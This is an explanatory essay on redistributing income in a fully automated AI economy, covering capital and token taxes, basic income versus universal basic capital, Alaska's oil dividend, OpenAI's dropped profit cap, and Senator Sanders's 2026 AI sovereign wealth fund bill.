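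*Redistributive Policies* gives a deeper reason to expect little from such taxes in the long run. In its model, production needs hardware, such as chips and robots, and thinking, which under full automation comes almost entirely from software. Neither is much use without the other, so the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. The formula that divides income between capital and labour also applies to hardware and software. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the two start with equal shares, a 16-fold rise in the ratio of software to hardware cuts software's share of income from 50% to about 6%, because an extra copy of a program is worth little without a chip to run it on. A 20% tax on software income would then raise only 1.2% of output, down from 10%, while a tax on hardware would bring in more and more.

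The share keeps falling only if software keeps outgrowing hardware. Elsewhere the paper assumes that both grow at the same rate in the long run, in which case the shares would stabilize and the token tax wouldn't dwindle.

In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Leonard Wossnig also treats income from AI as durable. He assumes that a company with an essential model can keep charging well above its costs, and he sets this extra profit at about an eighth of output. He finds that token taxes mostly fail to capture this profit when the owner is abroad. Britain could tax it with a levy on AI sales to British customers or on licence fees leaving the country, but not with a wealth tax on British residents. The United States, where many of the owners live, could use a wealth tax. In his simulations, wealth taxes cut the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to 0.15, though he warns that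 this depends on his assumptions.

### Capital can leave, or never get built

Trammell and Patel think countries would have to tax capital together, because an owner can avoid one country's tax by putting all new investment elsewhere, which soon has the same effect as moving existing factories abroad. Suppose someone has equal amounts of capital in two countries and reinvests all the returns in the one with lower taxes. That country would have twice as much of the capital as the other after about eight years at a 5% return, just over two years at 20%, and about seven months at 100%. Fully automated factories also wouldn't need to be near skilled workers, and some might operate at sea or in space, where no country could tax them.

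Other countries can punish a tax haven today because it has few workers and so a small economy. If machines did all the work, a haven that attracted enough of them could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel have only a faint hope that AI will make international agreements easier to monitor and enforce.

Owners can't move land abroad to avoid a tax, but a tax on natural resources can raise at most the roughly 5% of world income that their owners receive. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies buy permits before they build robots or computing capacity, and paying the revenue to citizens. *Redistributive Policies* points out that a permit requirement is harder to evade than a tax on existing capital.

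Albrecht objects that even a worldwide capital tax could hurt workers, because people can respond by saving less. If savers insist on earning 4% after tax, a 20% tax means machines must earn 5% before tax, so companies end up with fewer machines and each worker produces less. In the simplest version of this argument, with no wear and tear, σ equal to 1 and a capital share of one third, wages eventually fall by 11%. Workers lose wages equal to 7% of the original output, but the tax raises only 6%, so they would be worse off even if they received all the revenue. With a capital share of 70%, wages would fall by 41%.

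That is a strong argument against high capital taxes while most people still live on wages. But it depends on people stopping saving once returns fall to a particular level, and the ambitious rich people whom Trammell expects to save without limit might keep saving at lower returns. Someone without a job has no wage to lose and would gain from the payments immediately. The harm to workers disappears as wages do. This suggests a tax that starts low and rises as machines take over work, although owners who expected the increase might cut their saving before it happened.

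Bond and Kremens (2023) study the last stage of that process in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*. They derive a condition under which all national income goes to owners of capital, and they favour a tax-funded basic income as the remedy. Albrecht's objection has little force at that stage, but people would still have to accept slower growth.

### Cash or shares?

In an economy where income from capital averages $100,000 a person, a 30% tax on that income could fund a basic income of $30,000 a year for everyone. The government could instead transfer 30% of all shares into equal personal holdings, which would also pay each person $30,000 a year. *Redistributive Policies* calls such holdings universal basic capital. If income from capital doubled, the holdings would pay $60,000 without a new law. A basic income would double automatically only if the law already linked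 it to income from capital. If it were fixed at $30,000, it would fall from 30% of average capital income to 15%.

Basic income and basic capital differ in what owners would gain by resisting. An owner who pays a tax every year to fund a basic income has a reason to hide income, move investments abroad and lobby for the basic income to grow more slowly. With basic capital, citizens would receive their dividends wherever the company went. The paper calls this difference in incentives speculative, and it may be smaller than hoped. Controlling shareholders can keep profits inside a company or pay themselves high fees, leaving small shareholders with little. Owners would also have a strong reason to move their wealth before the transfer, and the government would have to repeat the transfer for companies founded later.

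People must not be able to sell their basic capital, or a few buyers would soon own it again. Russia gave every citizen a privatisation voucher in 1992. Many people sold theirs cheaply or put them into funds that collapsed, and a small group ended up with the most valuable companies.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare the choice to that between giving poor people cash and giving them food stamps. Cash lets people buy shares if they want them. But some would save too little, and if most people sold their shares or never bought any, everyone would suffer from the resulting concentration of power. A public fund is in between, because the state owns the shares and votes on the citizens' behalf. The most extreme option would let each citizen switch off some of the machines, much as workers can strike today. Trammell and Ho don't think basic income is bound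 to fail, since rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people who do no paid work. But the governments making those payments still need most of their other citizens.

How large a basic income AI could fund depends on how productive it becomes. Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, calculates that AI would need to be about five or six times as productive as existing automation before its profits could pay for a basic income worth 11% of GDP, or roughly $10,000 a year for each American. Raising the public's share of AI profits from 15% to 33% would halve the productivity required.

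### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from a public fund, the Alaska Permanent Fund, for more than forty years. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into the fund. It invests around the world, and the state can spend its earnings but not the principal. By 2025 the fund held more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 per resident.

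The state paid its first dividend, $1,000, in 1982. Children receive the same amount as adults. The payment has ranged from $331 in 1984 to $3,284 in 2022. In 2025 it was $1,000 again, which bought less than a third of what it had in 1982.

Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed similar trends before 1982. They found no change in the share of people with jobs, while part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey estimated that the dividend keeps between 15,000 and 25,000 Alaskans out of poverty each year. Another study found 14% more police reports of drug and alcohol incidents on the day after payment, and 8% fewer property crimes over the following four weeks. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how people would behave if they received $30,000 a year, or if no one needed their work.

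The dividend's political history is less encouraging. When the government asked voters in 1999 whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, 83% said no. After oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the dividend money in 2016, cutting each payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto because the constitution protects the fund's principal but not the payments. Since 2018 the state has taken about 5% of the fund's value each year and spent most of it on public services. Under the old formula, the 2025 dividend would have been more than $3,000.

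Alaska has no state income tax, so the dividend competes with schools and police for the same money. After full automation, every government could have to choose between dividends and public services. Alaskans' votes delayed the cut for years but didn't prevent it. Personal holdings of basic capital might be harder for politicians to take than a dividend they have to approve every year.

### OpenAI's profit cap

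OpenAI promised to share its profits, although no law required it to. It started as a non-profit, and in March 2019 it set up a company that could take outside investment. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would get everything above that. OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later investors, but The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a limit of 100 times the investment would rise to 619 times in ten years.

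In October 2025 OpenAI dropped the caps and gave its investors ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth around $130 billion at the time. Its percentage falls when the company issues new shares to other investors, but it gets more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The foundation also appoints the company's board.

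The new arrangement is better for the non-profit if OpenAI is moderately successful and much worse if it is extraordinarily successful. Imagine that investors had put in $10 billion, all with a 100-fold cap. Leaving out the extra shares, the non-profit would receive:

| Total payout | With the cap | With 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | $500 billion | $390 billion |
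| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The cap would therefore have mattered most if OpenAI had ended up doing a large part of the world's work. OpenAI said in May 2025 that the old structure had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AI, but not with many strong competitors. That argument is reasonable, but the change also shows how weak the promise was, since the company could renegotiate it once investors had hundreds of billions of dollars at stake. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could bargain over the change because they oversee charities, but ordinary people had no claim to enforce. Neither structure promised anyone a payment, and the Foundation decides which causes to support.

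### What the new Congress might do

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger transfer. Under his U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the largest AI companies would give half their shares to a public fund. In the bill's findings, he describes AI as a public resource that derives its value from people's books, code, research and conversations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a seven-member commission would run the fund, which would get voting rights and seats on the companies' boards. The service expects that companies or shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional.

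*US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) reports an estimate that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and pay each American $1,000 from an initial 5% dividend. The figures are consistent, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,000 per American. But American companies' dividends have recently been only a little over 1% of their share prices, so the fund would have to sell shares or rely on rising share prices to pay the rest. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that money would also go to housing and other public needs.

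Each person's part of the fund would be worth about $20,600. Existing shareholders would lose half their stakes, so someone with more than about $41,000 in these companies would lose more than they gained, if nothing else changed. Most Americans own far less than that.

The idea has support outside the left. Vice President JD Vance indicated in June that the White House would back government ownership of AI shares, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg reported that month that President Trump also liked the idea of making the public partners in the companies. OpenAI had called for a public wealth fund in April. But the income from the government's existing shareholdings has no set purpose, and nothing would automatically direct AI income to people who lost their jobs.

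The American Action Forum, a centre-right research group, argues that a government with shares in the leading companies would be tempted to protect them from competitors. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, fears that such close ties could lead to mass surveillance. A fund that sent its income to politicians could also make the government less dependent on its citizens, as state-owned oil industries have done in some countries. Paying most of the income directly to the public would reduce that danger, though Alaska's experience suggests politicians might later take some of it back.

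In a July survey, 69% of Americans surveyed supported moving half of big AI companies' stock into a public fund (Stanciuc 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). That support could fall once opponents begin campaigning, especially among people whose pension funds hold the shares.

Sanders's bill had little chance in the outgoing Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, but the bill lapses with the old Congress, so he will have to reintroduce it after they take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. A special budget procedure lets the Senate pass taxes by a simple majority, though the bill's provisions on board seats and voting rights might not qualify. Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. In the next two years, a smaller public stake that companies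 accept voluntarily seems more likely than a compulsory transfer of half their shares.

Economists outside the campaign are also studying public ownership. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) include taxing and owning capital among the possible responses to a range of long-term scenarios.

### What one person's political action is worth

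Suppose a person has a one in 10 million chance of deciding whether the country adopts a policy worth $100,000 to each of its 260 million adults. The expected gains are

to that person = $100,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = $0.01

to all adults = 260,000,000 × $0.01 = $2.6 million

Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that a voter in a few closely fought states had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the 2008 US presidential election. The national average was 1 in 60 million.

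The $2.6 million is too high for most real votes. Redistribution takes money from some people to give to others, and if a dollar is worth a tenth as much to those who pay as to those who receive it, the net gain is about $2.3 million. If winning the election raises the policy's chance of passing by only ten percentage points, the figure drops to $234,000. A voter might also be wrong about the policy. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that it does this much good and a 40% chance that it does equal harm should count only a fifth of the gain, or about $47,000. An hour spent voting is still worthwhile for someone who values their time at $30 an hour and cares about a stranger's dollar at least 1/1,500 as much as their own, but not for someone who cares only about their own money.

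A movement faces the same problem. If a million people campaigned together and raised the policy's chance of success by ten percentage points, every adult in the country could expect to gain $10,000. On average, each campaigner's effort would account for one cent of that. Each would do almost as well by leaving the work to others, but if everyone did so, that expected gain would disappear.

Organising can give one person more influence than a single vote. In Alan Gerber and Donald Green's 1998 experiment in New Haven, face-to-face visits raised turnout by about nine percentage points among the people reached, though later studies usually found smaller effects. If the effect is three points, a volunteer who talks to 100 supporters adds three votes. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact had almost no average effect on which candidate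 people chose in American general elections, so reminding supporters to vote seems a better use of time than arguing with opponents. Signing MoveOn's *Tell Congress* petition for the Sanders bill takes a minute, but one more name probably changes very little.

The odds are also better in small elections. In 2017 two candidates for Virginia's House of Delegates finished with 11,608 votes each. Officials drew the winner's name from a bowl, which gave the Republicans control of the chamber. One more vote for the loser would have changed that. However, a state legislature can't tax AI companies across the whole country, so changing the result of a state election would achieve less.

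Expertise helps most with details that few other people are working on. Beardsley Ruml, the treasurer of Macy's department store, campaigned for Americans to pay income tax from each paycheck, and Congress adopted a modified version of the idea in 1943. Ruml was also chairman of the New York Federal Reserve Bank, so he had access that most experts lack. But even a small chance of improving a rule can be valuable. If an economist has a 1% chance of persuading a committee to link a dividend to income from capital, and the link would be worth $100 to each of 260 million adults, the expected gain is $260 million for the country and $1 for the economist.

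Donations work best when a campaign has useful work it can't afford. If each extra $100 brings out one more supporter, a $1,000 gift adds ten votes. The same gift to a campaign that has already contacted every likely supporter may add none. Donations to research or to a legal defence of the policy could achieve more than either gift, but their effects are much harder to measure.

### Saving when redistribution is likely

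The larger the redistribution, the more it would reduce the value of private savings. A worker might spend $60,000 a year now and fear having to live on $15,000 after losing their wage. As in the earlier example, an extra $10,000 saved grows to $16,300 over ten years, and a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as well off.

| Yearly basic income | Living standard without the extra savings | Worth of the $16,300, in today's spending |
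|---|---|---|
| None | $15,000 | $65,200 |
| $1,000 | $16,000 | $61,100 |
| $10,000 | $25,000 | $39,100 |
| $30,000 | $45,000 | $21,700 |
| $300,000 | $315,000 | $3,100 |

The $1,000 in Sanders's plan hardly changes the case for saving. Even with a basic income of $30,000 a year, the extra savings would be worth about twice what they cost. Spending the $10,000 now is better only if the worker can count on a basic income above roughly $83,000. Savings are worth most if the policy fails, so someone who campaigns for a basic income still has good reason to save.

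The calculation can be different for AI shares, because the policy might take some of them. A worker who bought AI shares as insurance could lose half of them under Sanders's plan, but would receive the dividend. A progressive tax that exempted modest wealth would not affect most of these savers.

Benefits reserved for the poor can penalise saving. Supplemental Security Income, an American programme for elderly and disabled people with low incomes, generally excludes single people with more than $2,000 in assets, not counting things like their home. If payments after automation had a similar limit, a worker who had saved $16,300 might have to spend most of it before receiving anything. A basic income for everyone would let savers keep their money and still receive the payments.
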